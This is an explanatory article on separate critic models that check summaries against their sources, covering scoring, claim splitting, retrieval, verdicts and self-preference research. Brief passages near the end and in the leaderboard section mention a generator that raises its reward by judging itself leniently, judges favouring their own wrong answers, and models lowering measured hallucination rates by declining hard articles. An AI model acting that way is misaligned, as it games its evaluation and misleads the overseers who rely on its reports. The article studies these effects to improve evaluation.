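# Training a separate critic model to check answers against their evidence

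## What a factual-support critic is and where the idea came from

Language models often summarise documents or answer questions using search results, and sometimes they make statements that their sources do not support. A factual-support critic is a model that reads the summary or answer alongside its source and reports any statements the source does not support. Researchers built early versions around 2019 to check news summaries, and several companies now sell such critics.

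The *generator* is the model that writes the answer, and the *critic* is the model that judges it. A *claim* is a single checkable statement from the answer, and the *evidence* is the source text the critic checks it against. The usual verdicts are *supported* if the evidence establishes the claim, *contradicted* if the evidence conflicts with it, and *unverified* if the evidence does neither. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a CNN story about the video game Space Invaders. The story dates the game's development in Japan to the late 1970s, but a summariser changed the date to "back in 1970". The evidence supports Japan as the place of development but contradicts the date. If the summariser had added the designer's name and the story had never mentioned him, the name would be unverified. Some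 critics also write a *critique*, which names the error and the relevant evidence. Many test sets combine contradicted and unverified claims into one class, "unsupported".

### Support is a different question from truth

Suppose a newspaper article says the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 instead of 1932, and doesn't say what the bridge is made of. A critic checking a summary against this article has to mark the 1923 date as supported, even though it is false. If the summary mentions the bridge's steel arch, the critic has to mark that claim as unverified, although it is true. And if the generator corrects the year to 1932 using what it learned in training, the critic has to mark the correct date as contradicted.

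That last outcome follows from the question the critic answers, though it looks perverse. Kryściński and colleagues distinguish fact checking, which tests a statement against everything known, from consistency checking, which tests it only against a source that may itself be wrong. Anyone with the source open can settle the narrower question of consistency, and it is often what the user wants to know. Someone reading a summary of a contract, for example, cares what that contract says, even if its terms are unusual.

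For some years the difference between an unsupported statement and a false one hardly mattered in practice. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) counted every addition as an error, true or not, on the grounds that summarisers of the day were mostly wrong when they added something. *Fine-grained Factual Consistency Assessment for Abstractive Summarization Models* (Zhang, Niu and Wei, 2021) cites a figure of over 90% wrong. That argument is weaker for later models. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses FaithBench, a set of 750 summaries of deliberately hard articles, written by ten later language models, including GPT-4o. Its human annotators labelled content "benign" if it was true but absent from the article. In 84 summaries a benign addition was the worst fault, while in 396 the annotators found a contradiction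 or an unsupported statement that they did not excuse. A critic of support should flag the benign additions too, and the user can decide whether to remove them.

Sources can also disagree. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 instances that an automatic checker had flagged in answers about heart medicine. Of these, 37 were mismatches between versions and 50 were deviations between sources. Improving the critic cannot remove cases like these, because someone first has to decide which text counts as the evidence.

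### Balanced accuracy

Test sets for critics are usually lopsided, which makes plain accuracy a poor score. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a checking system that they sell, and one of their test sets holds 558 claims from summaries of news articles. Human annotators had marked 501 of the claims as supported and 57 as unsupported. A critic that accepted everything would be right 90% of the time and would catch nothing. Researchers therefore mostly report balanced accuracy, the mean of two rates:

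$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{supported claims accepted}}{\text{all supported claims}} + \frac{\text{unsupported claims caught}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}\right)$$

The accept-everything critic gets a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Based on the rates that Hobbs and Hinson report, their system accepted 476 supported claims and caught 33 unsupported ones among those 558 claims, for a balanced accuracy of 76.5%. One of the models inside the system, used alone, accepted 488 and caught 21, for 67.1%. Both were right on exactly 509 claims, so their plain accuracy is the same, although the full system caught about one and a half times as many unsupported claims.

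By convention, the formula weights the two rates equally. When a missed error would do far more harm than a false alarm, as with a drug dose, the user needs to see the rates separately.

### Tuning a critic, and the fluency it may lose

Most critics start as general-purpose models and are then trained further. *Supervised fine-tuning* adjusts a model's weights until it reproduces the desired outputs for a set of example inputs. For a critic, the input is a source and a claim, and the output is a verdict, perhaps with a critique.

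In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying example outputs. A reward function scores the attempts, and training makes ones like the high-scoring attempts more likely. A developer can train the critic this way, rewarding correct verdicts, or can use the critic's scores as the reward for training the generator. Laban and colleagues list work from 2018 onwards that took the second approach, rewarding summarisers for consistency with the source.

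An *adapter* is a small set of added weights that specialises a model while its original weights stay unchanged. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, made their critic by training an adapter for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. They used QLoRA, which trains the adapter on top of a compressed copy of the model. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while it is attached, the model may still behave as narrowly as one whose weights have all changed.

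The worry about all this tuning is that the critic loses general abilities as it gets better at checking, an effect known as *forgetting*. "General fluency" is a convenient name for what is at risk, but it covers three abilities that can come apart:

- writing coherent text, which a critic needs if it is to explain its verdicts;
- following new instructions, such as a request to ignore rounding differences or to treat headings as part of the evidence;
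- reasoning outside its task, for instance solving an algebra problem or planning a piece of software.

Existing critics differ widely in what they output. *HHEM 2.1*, a post by Vectara, which sells checking tools, describes the company's HHEM model as a classifier that returns a score and cannot write a sentence. Vectara claims this makes it faster and cheaper than a language model acting as judge. Oh and colleagues trained a critic that gives a reason and an error type for each sentence of a summary, always in one fixed format. Either design is adequate for a user who needs only what it outputs.

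These abilities are separate from the fluency of the generator's answers, which is a property of the text under review. Human raters have long scored fluency separately from factual support. In SummEval, one of the datasets that Laban and colleagues use, annotators gave each summary separate marks for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A well-written answer can be wrong, and good writing makes the error harder to spot. Hobbs and Hinson admit that an AI-drafted message of theirs credited a lawyer with winning an appellate decision he had only written about. The sentence read naturally and was sent without being checked.

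### From entailment classifiers to language models

*An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) divides early checkers into two families, entailment classifiers and question-answering checkers. Their ideas have lasted better than their scores, which are now out of date. The models were tiny by today's standards, and they judged the output of summarisers that have long since been replaced.

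Entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) establishes another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. Large datasets of such sentence pairs existed by 2018, and models did nearly as well on them as people. The obvious way to apply this to summaries, with the document as the premise and its summary as the hypothesis, worked badly. Kryściński and colleagues tuned BERT, a small text-reading model from Google, on entailment data, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 51.5% on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Tuning it on fact-checking data gave 52.1%. Their own critic, FactCC, was the same BERT tuned on news sentences that simple rules had altered, for example by swapping a name or inserting a "not", and it reached 74.2%. FactCC was separate from the generators it judged. *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive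 Summarization* (2020) used it to score a new summariser that shared no parameters with it.

Laban and colleagues instead attributed the failure to using entailment models trained on single sentences to judge whole documents. In one of their examples, nothing in the document supports the last sentence of the summary, yet the entailment model gave a 0.91 probability that the document entailed the summary when it received both texts whole. When it received one document sentence at a time, it never scored that last sentence above 0.04. Their checker, SummaC, scores every pair of document and summary sentences and combines the results. It averaged 74.4% over six datasets, five points above earlier work.

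This is hard to reconcile with an objection that Kryściński and colleagues had already raised. A summary sentence may condense several source sentences, or contain a "he" who is named two lines earlier, in which case no single pair of sentences can show whether the summary is supported. Zhang and colleagues still compared pairs, but fewer of them. Their system picks the three source sentences most relevant to a claim, scores each against it, and weights the scores by importance. It reached 80.4% on FactCC's test set, so the objection, though sound, was evidently not the main limit on the early checkers.

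Question-answering checkers test a summary less directly. One model writes questions, another answers them twice, once from the document and once from the summary, and the checker compares the answers. Questions drawn from the summary reveal what the summariser got wrong or made up, while questions drawn from the document reveal what it left out. QAFactEval (2022), a later checker of this type, draws its questions from the summary. AlignScore (2023) is an entailment checker. According to Tamber and colleagues, it extended the entailment approach by training on several related tasks at once and scoring larger chunks of text.

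Next came language models tuned as critics, which can describe an error as well as flag it. Oh and colleagues trained one that scored 73.4% on single sentences, up from 57.4% before tuning. FactCC's 74.2% and SummaC's 74.4% come from different test sets, so comparing the three scores doesn't show whether critics improved over five years. Running one checker on old and new summaries gives a fairer sense of how the problem has changed. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the larger version of AlignScore scored 72.7% on summaries by older systems and 50.3%, about chance, on the newer ones in FaithBench. Part of that drop is by design, because FaithBench uses articles on which automatic checkers had disagreed. The newest critics, typed decision models, again produce no text and return only probabilities for the answer options supplied with the question.

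### Why summaries still need checking

Better generators have not made factual-support critics unnecessary, at least by the most widely cited measure, a public leaderboard that Vectara runs. Hobbs and Hinson report its table of 22 October 2026, in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

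Those percentages are the share of each model's summaries that HHEM flags as hallucinated. Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, and tells it to summarise them using only the information in the passage. HHEM then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. A long summary with one bad claim can count the same as one with ten, and most claims in a flagged summary may be supported by the article. The calculation excludes refusals, so a model can lower its rate by declining the hard articles, which is why Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

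The larger reservation is that the figures come from a specialised critic sold by the company that runs the leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, found that the free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, had an average balanced accuracy of 65.8% on whole summaries. The leaderboard now uses the commercial version, so that figure does not apply directly, but some error surely remains, and it matters most when hallucinations are rare. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of summaries contained an unsupported claim, and the critic caught 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones, the measured rate would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or about 8.8%, and more than half of the flags would be false alarms.

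Real audits show similar results. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 235 of the 606 flagged instances were the checker's own mistakes. The exact percentages on a leaderboard like Vectara's, and small gaps between models, therefore deserve little trust. But 284 of the flagged instances were real hallucinations, and few of those were wild inventions. The audit grouped them into 59 distinct entries, two thirds of which concerned a numeric threshold or the strength and logic of a recommendation. A reader would have to check the guideline to catch these errors.

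## How a critic inspects a summary, step by step

Most critics follow roughly the same procedure. The critic splits the summary into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, looks for relevant passages in the source, compares the claim with those passages and gives a verdict. It then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole summary and, if it can generate text, explains the errors. Some critics instead compare a whole sentence with a whole document and return a single number, without listing the individual facts they have to check.

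An invented example can run through all the steps. Suppose the source is a short report on a drug trial:

> The trial enrolled 412 adults. Pain fell by 18% in the treatment group and by 11% in the placebo group. Two patients withdrew, both from the placebo group.

A generator summarises it like this:

> In a trial of 412 adults, pain fell by 18% with the drug and by 11% with placebo. Two of the treated patients withdrew. It has since been approved.

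### Splitting the summary into claims

The first sentence of the summary holds three facts, and a single verdict on it could not show which of them was wrong. *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small critic of the same name, gives a real example. A generated sentence stated that some airlines blame weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". That sentence contains four facts, two about what the airlines blame and two about what the experts dispute. The expert in the source disagreed about labour but accepted that airlines cannot control the weather, so the source supports every fact except the experts' disagreement about weather.

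Critics usually split text into claims by prompting a language model. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a splitter called Claimify that works in three stages. It removes content that can't be checked, such as the word "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag, then resolves ambiguous wording, and finally writes out the separate claims. They compared it with three other splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o as the judge. VeriScore was the most faithful, with 99.2% of its claims following from the original text, but it captured only 56% of the checkable details. Of Claimify's claims, 99.0% followed from the text, and they captured 88% of the checkable details.

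For a critic, missing claims are a worse fault than distorted ones, because no later step can catch an error in a claim that the splitter never extracted. A distorted claim still gets a verdict that someone can look into. Claimify also misses some claims, because when it can't resolve an ambiguity, it discards the entire sentence, including the clear parts. A critic built on Claimify should report these sentences as unchecked.

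Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, and that further splitting could produce claims as basic as "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which one method found an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another found 32.9. These differences affect the final score, as the trial example will show.

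Outright mistakes in splitting seem to be uncommon and mostly mild. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for veterinary answers, reports a manual review of 120 text segments. Eleven had problems: five changed slightly in meaning, three were not fully split, two left a pronoun unexplained, and one produced claims with no information. Correcting these by hand changed the scores of the affected segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. Slight changes of meaning can still matter. If a splitter turned "pain fell by 18% with the drug" into "the drug reduced pain by 18%", the claim would wrongly attribute the whole fall to the drug, since pain also fell by 11% on placebo.

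Splitting adds work because the critic has to check each claim separately. *MiniCheck* tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark of human-labelled datasets for checking claims against documents. With splitting, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, the best MiniCheck model's fell from 74.7% to 73.3%, and the number of checks grew two to four times. On these figures, the reason to split a sentence is to find out which part is wrong, not to make the overall verdict more accurate.

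### Making each claim understandable on its own

A claim extracted from a sentence can lose the context that made it true. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith argued for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker could then find that Smith opposes regulating AI and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was accurate. Missing context can also lead a checker to accept a claim on irrelevant evidence. It might find support for "Miller has been described as an architect" in a text about a man who designs buildings, when the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

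They argue that missing context matters only if adding it would change the outcome, and they test for this. A model writes a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, and a checker finds evidence for both versions. The two verdicts should agree. With Google as the search engine, between 78% and 81% of claims from the four splitters passed. The failures included cases like Miller's, where both versions had support but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one.

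The splitter can also add the wrong context. Claimify therefore puts inferred words in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that a reader can tell them from what the answer stated. In the trial summary, the "it" in "it has since been approved" presumably refers to the drug, but grammatically could refer to the trial. If the splitter replaced "it" with "the trial", the claim could match a sentence about ethics approval, and the critic would then accept it.

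Rewriting claims to include their context matters less for a critic that already has the right document than for one that searches the web. In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 rewrote claims this way, changing between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. The rewriting left GPT-4's accuracy as a critic unchanged and slightly lowered that of several smaller critics. This is probably because the claim and the document are about the same thing, so the critic can guess who "he" is. If the critic first has to find the evidence, a claim beginning with "it" makes a poor search query. In a hand check of 410 extracted claims, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found 13 that could not stand alone and only one that misstated the original.

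### Finding the evidence in a long document

A critic can read a three-sentence source whole, but a full trial report may be too long for a small model, and even a large model may have trouble picking out the relevant lines. Critics therefore either split the document into chunks or retrieve a few passages for each claim.

AlignScore, the entailment checker from 2023, divides the source into consecutive chunks of a fixed size. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, object that such cuts ignore sections and paragraphs. In the trial report, a cut could fall between "two patients withdrew" and "both were in the placebo group", and neither chunk would settle the claim about withdrawals. Their method, StructScore, parses the document into a tree that shows which phrases and sentences elaborate on which others, then cuts between branches. When the parser fails, StructScore uses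 the document's paragraphs and sentences instead.

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, use retrieval. A small model turns every sentence of the source and the summary into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. For each summary sentence $s$, the system picks the $K$ closest source sentences and adds $w$ neighbouring sentences on either side of each, which gives $K$ short passages $d_1, \dots, d_K$. A checker $M$ scores the sentence against every passage, and the best score counts:

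$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} M(s, d_k)$$

Including neighbouring sentences often affects the score. On summaries of European court judgments, AlignScore's average score rose from 0.36 with no neighbours to 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. The score from SummaC's simpler version, which compares single sentences, rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. There were no human labels to compare these scores with, so they show that AlignScore found more support in wider passages, but not whether it became more accurate.

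Wider passages only partly answer the earlier objection to comparing sentence pairs, because the evidence may be pages apart. Suppose the trial report mentions on page 3 that patients 17 and 203 withdrew, and lists each patient's group in a table on page 9. Together these contradict the summary, but neither does alone. A critic that scores passages one at a time would find no contradiction and label the claim unverified. Broad claims are especially prone to this problem, because they condense many passages and resemble each only a little. Mujahid and colleagues measured how similar each summary sentence was to the source as a whole. In legal judgments and science fiction stories, most checkers gave lower scores to sentences that resembled much of the source. In summaries of several computer science papers, such sentences often scored higher, perhaps because the papers repeated one another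 and any one of them was enough to check the sentence.

Retrieval also makes "unverified" ambiguous, since support for a claim may be missing from the whole source or only from the retrieved passages. A critic can establish that the trial source never mentions approval by checking all of it, but not by checking only five retrieved passages. For a long document, it would be sensible to search again with different wording before marking a claim unverified.

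People do not agree exactly on which passages count as evidence, and neither do models. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had eight language models pick out the evidence for claims in machine-learning papers. The models usually agreed on the central passage but differed on how much of the surrounding text to include, and some claims had several valid passages. James and colleagues numbered the sentences and asked the models for the numbers, so that they could not misquote the paper, and then merged adjacent sentences into passages.

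Matching evidence to claims matters more once a critic has split a claim into smaller ones. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split rumours from Twitter into smaller claims and checked them against news articles. A language model judging each rumour whole had a balanced accuracy of 60.7%. When the model was given the smaller claims with correct human verdicts on each, it reached 61.2% if every claim came with all the evidence, and 65.6% if each claim came with only its own passages.

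That is an upper bound, since a real critic has no human verdicts to use. When Akhter and colleagues substituted the model's own verdicts, accuracy was 64.3% with matched passages, though this varied a lot between runs, and 44.1% with all the evidence repeated. Automatic retrieval would probably do worse than 64.3%, because human annotators had chosen the matched passages. Still, splitting claims without also splitting the evidence looks like a bad idea. It lowered balanced accuracy from 74.5% to 71.2% on a larger fact-checking dataset, where no human had matched the passages.

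### Giving a verdict

With a claim and its evidence side by side, an entailment checker returns a score, and the developer sets a cut-off, often 0.5. A language model can give one of the three verdicts directly. For the trial summary, the results should be these:

| Claim | Evidence in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 adults. | "enrolled 412 adults" | Supported |
| Pain fell by 18% with the drug. | "18% in the treatment group" | Supported |
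| Pain fell by 11% with placebo. | "11% in the placebo group" | Supported |
| Two treated patients withdrew. | "both from the placebo group" | Contradicted |
| The drug has been approved. | None | Unverified |

A careless critic would get the fourth claim wrong because almost all of its words, including the number, appear in the source, and only the group is different. Critics can also make mistakes with negation. "Nobody taking the drug withdrew" follows from the source but contains a negation that the source lacks. When Mujahid and colleagues rewrote summaries using logically equivalent negations, several checkers' scores changed, including MiniCheck's on legal texts.

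Some claims do not fit neatly into the three usual verdicts. James and colleagues study claims that go further than their evidence without contradicting it, and score them from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). "The drug reduced pain by 18%" is such a claim. It should count as unverified, but the critique should also mention the placebo result, because the number 18 does appear in the source and saying only "not in the source" would be confusing.

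A developer can also use ordinary code to decide the final verdict. In Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, two model roles propose quotations for or against a claim, and code confirms that each quotation occurs in the cited passage. An auditing model then judges what each quotation establishes, without being told which side proposed it. Code marks the claim refuted if the accepted quotations only contradict it, supported if they only support it, and conflicting if there are unresolved quotations on both sides. The system abstains if there are no accepted quotations.

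This leaves a record that a person can follow, but it improved accuracy only slightly. On 300 real-world claims, a single small model was right 186 times. Using the quotation system's verdict whenever it reached one, and the small model's otherwise, raised the total to 195. Asking the small model five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 at a similar cost. A verified quotation can still be irrelevant or misread, and between 77% and 81% of the quotation system's verdicts were correct.

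Pavlíček and colleagues also found that a larger model from the same family was right only 156 times, mainly because it abstained much more often. Whether such caution is good depends on how the verdict is used. Akhter and colleagues argue that a model in doubt should prefer "unverified", since a wrong "contradicted" misleads later steps. Their results support this only weakly. The more cautious of their two models chose "unverified" for 35% of the smaller claims, against 16% for the other, but it recognised only 4% of the false ones, against 31%. Its final verdicts were less accurate even with matched evidence, at 59.6% against 64.3%. When a critic checks a summary, "unverified" flags the claim, so a critic that chooses it whenever it is unsure will raise many false alarms.

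### Combining the verdicts

Three of the five claims in the trial summary have support, so its average score is 0.6. A stricter rule fails the whole summary if any claim lacks support, so this summary fails. The average is useful for comparing two generators over thousands of summaries, but the stricter rule is better for deciding whether a particular summary is safe to publish, because a summary with 20 claims and one wrong dose would still average 0.95.

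The average also depends on how the splitter divides the summary into claims. If it had kept the two pain figures together as one claim, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. If it had split the first claim into "the trial enrolled 412 people" and "the participants were adults", the score would be 4/6, or 0.67. Under the strict rule, the same summary fails in all three cases.

The strict rule has its own weakness because false alarms add up. Suppose a critic wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of one another. A flawless summary with five claims would fail about 10% of the time, and one with 20 claims would fail about 33% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{20}$). Developers who use the strict rule on long summaries therefore need a critic with very few false alarms, or a person to check the flags.

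When the critic returns scores between 0 and 1 instead of verdicts, the equivalent of the strict rule is to take the lowest score. Zhong and Litman keep the choice between averaging and taking the minimum, but first adjust the scores according to where each sentence sits in the summary's structure. Across 3,138 summary sentences, those with errors tended to be less central. StructScore therefore changes a sentence's score $s_i$ to

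$$f(s_i) = s_i^{\,1 + (\bar{x} - x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ measures how central the sentence is and $\bar{x}$ is the average for the summary. A sentence 0.2 less central than average would have its score lowered from 0.80 to about 0.77. StructScore also adjusts for complex sentences, on the grounds that they contain more errors. The data behind this second adjustment are mixed. Of the sentences that named the wrong person or thing, 79% were made of several linked phrases, compared with 69% of error-free sentences, but for sentences with the wrong verb or relation the figure was 67%.

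### Writing the critique

A score of 0.6 does not tell the generator what to change. A useful critique names the claim, gives the verdict, quotes the evidence and proposes a correction, and Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, train a critic to do this sentence by sentence. For the trial summary, it could read:

> The source contradicts the claim "Two of the treated patients withdrew." It reads, "Two patients withdrew, both from the placebo group." A corrected sentence would be "Two patients in the placebo group withdrew." The claim "It has since been approved" is unverified because the source does not mention approval of the drug. Deleting the sentence or citing a source for it would fix this. The other three claims match the source and need no changes.

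The second item needs careful wording. If the critic wrote "the drug has not been approved", that claim would also be unsupported, and the generator might put it in the revised summary. The last line makes the generator less likely to rewrite sentences that were already right. With a vaguer critique, such as "the summary contains inaccuracies about the patients", the generator would have to find the error again.

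### Checking by questions and answers

Question-answering checkers answer the same questions from the source and from the summary, then compare the answers. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) presents an early system, QAGS. It generates questions about names and noun phrases in the summary and keeps the 20 most probable. It then measures how many words each pair of answers shares and averages the results.

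For the trial summary, the question "How many adults took part?" has the same answer, 412, in the source and the summary. For "Which group did the patients who withdrew belong to?", the answer is the placebo group in the source and the treatment group in the summary. A question about the drug's approval has an answer only in the summary. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) lets the model reply "Unknown" in such cases, and so counts unsupported additions separately from mismatched answers. Unsupported additions correspond roughly to unverified claims, and mismatched answers to contradicted ones.

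This method works well for names, places and numbers. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a summary of a knife attack gave the attacker the wrong first name and moved the attack from a hall in London to a Cambridge University building, and the questions exposed both errors. Anyone can read the questions and answers and see what went wrong. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them as feedback, giving the generator the question and the answer from the source.

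Comparing the answers by their wording can cause two kinds of error. One is to reject a correct answer. Wang and colleagues examined 400 sets of questions and answers by hand, and in 8% of them both answers were right but were worded too differently to score as a match. The more dangerous error is to accept a wrong answer. One version of LongSumEval accepts two answers if their word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.6. "The placebo group" and "the treatment group" share two words out of three, for an overlap of 0.67, so the wrong group would pass. *TRUE* (2022) describes a checker called Q² that avoids this by using an entailment model to test whether one answer follows from the other.

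Wrong answers from the question-answering model were a larger problem in 2020, when the model in QAGS answered 32.5% of the questions incorrectly from the article. LongSumEval uses general language models instead, and its rankings agree much better with human judgements on short news articles than on long government reports. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its larger model scored 0.67 on the news articles and 0.12 on the reports.

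The most serious difficulty, which Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett identified in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022), is that a question drawn from a faulty summary often contains the fault. Better models do not remove this difficulty. From the trial summary, for example, a model might generate the question "How many treated patients withdrew?" The answer is two according to the summary and none according to the source, so the checker flags the number. But the number is right, and the error is the word "treated", which the question repeats. If the answering model overlooks that word and also answers "two" from the source, the checker misses the error.

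In one set of very short news summaries that contained errors, 93% of the questions from the checker QAFactEval repeated a detail that the source did not support. QAFactEval and similar checkers also ask only about nouns and names, but about a quarter of the wrong words in the test sets were of other kinds, such as verbs. As a result, the checkers could be reasonably good at telling faulty summaries from sound ones and still point to the wrong words. A trivial method that flagged any word missing from the source located the errors better. Even when Kamoi and colleagues had people write the questions, the checkers did no better at finding the errors.

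## Whether the generator can serve as its own critic

A general-purpose language model can carry out every step of this inspection when prompted, so a developer could ask the model that wrote the summary to check its own work instead of using a second model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models both to summarise what a passage says about a topic and to criticise such summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in them were harder to find, and they could use the critiques to improve the summaries. But the models also seemed to detect flaws that their critiques left out.

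A model that finds some of its own errors may still find fewer than a separate critic would. There are four arguments for using a separate one:

- The generator may repeat its own mistakes, because whatever made it misread the source while writing can make it misread the source again while checking.
- It may favour text that it wrote itself.
- Training for writing and training for judging may pull the same weights in different directions.
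- If its own verdicts supply the reward in training, it can raise the reward by judging more leniently.

How much a separate critic helps depends on how it is separated from the generator. A developer can prompt the same model again to check its answer, train a second set of weights from the same starting model, or use a critic from another *family*. A family is a line of related models from one developer, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen.

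### Repeating its own mistakes

In the trial summary in the last section, the generator wrote that two treated patients had withdrawn, when both were in the placebo group. If this was a one-off error, the generator would probably catch it when checking that one claim against the source. But if it has trouble with sentences of this kind, it will probably misread the source sentence again.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured how often models prefer their own answers when those answers are wrong. They used maths problems, multiple-choice exam questions and short programs, all with objectively correct answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of seven others, seeing each pair twice with the order reversed. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest of the eleven, was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its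 own answer 86% of the time on the maths problems and 73% of the time on the exam questions.

On the maths and exam questions, stronger models made fewer errors but accepted a larger share of those errors as correct when checking their own answers. When errors are rare, an overall score can hide this, just as a critic that accepts every answer still scores high on plain accuracy.

The same experiments also provide the best evidence that a separate critic isn't always better. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three tasks. A critic much weaker than the generator could therefore do worse than the generator checking its own answers, even with the generator's blind spots.

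None of these tasks came with a source. The judge had to work out or remember the answer, so a model that lacked it while writing probably lacked it while judging too. A factual-support critic is given the evidence and only has to read it correctly, so it should repeat the generator's mistakes less often. Background knowledge can still lead it to repeat them. In the Harbour Bridge example, the generator corrected the article's date from memory. If the same model checks the summary, it has the same memory and may accept the new date without noticing that the article contradicts it.

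### Favouring its own text

Self-preference is awkward to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got round this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. They gave 620 questions from practising US doctors to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Every model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names. For each answer, the bias is

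$$\text{rank bias} = \text{mean rank from the seven other judges} - \text{rank from the model that wrote it}$$

If the other judges put an answer fourth on average and its own model put it second, the bias is +2.

On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight favoured themselves, from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bias did not follow the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 5's answers ranked highest by a wide margin, and its bias was 0.97. The Qwen models' answers ranked last, but the Qwen models still placed them higher than the other judges did. Hiding the writers' names did not reduce the bias. In a test on 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 with names hidden and 1.15 with names visible. The judges were presumably responding to a familiar style, or to content they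 agreed with.

The judges also scored each answer out of five, and the pattern was much less consistent than in the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, while ranking them 2.22 positions higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher. Part of this variation arises because some judges are strict or generous with every model's answers. A factual-support critic usually gives each claim a separate verdict, which is closer to scoring than to ranking, so a ranking bias of 1.22 positions is a poor guide to how many unsupported claims a generator would fail to flag in its own summaries. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so some of the models may have been right to prefer their own.

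A model can also side with its own answer without any favouritism. If it believes in a wrong dose, it will rank its own answer with that dose highly, and it would do the same for anyone else's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference, and recorded how likely the judge was to choose that. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

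$$\text{excess} = P(\text{chooses its own inferior answer}) - P(\text{chooses another model's inferior answer})$$

They reran four earlier sets of experiments this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. After they subtracted the control, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured was left, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The rest of the apparent bias came from hard questions, on which the judges were unsure or wrong regardless of who had written the answer.

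Some models still clearly preferred their own answers. On exam questions that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong, the probability that it chose its own answer was 65%, 23 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern on news summaries, the material closest to what a factual-support critic checks. They chose their own inferior summaries about half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often. That result is weaker than it looks because it covers only two old models, each test used between 59 and 173 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

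A model may approve an unsupported claim in its own summary because it is biased toward its own wording or because it is bad at judging claims of that kind. The control matters for the choice of critic because these causes call for different remedies. A model that is bad at judging such claims would make the same mistake with another model's summary, and a second model of similar ability might do no better with the first model's summary. In that case, using a separate critic is not enough unless it is also better at checking.

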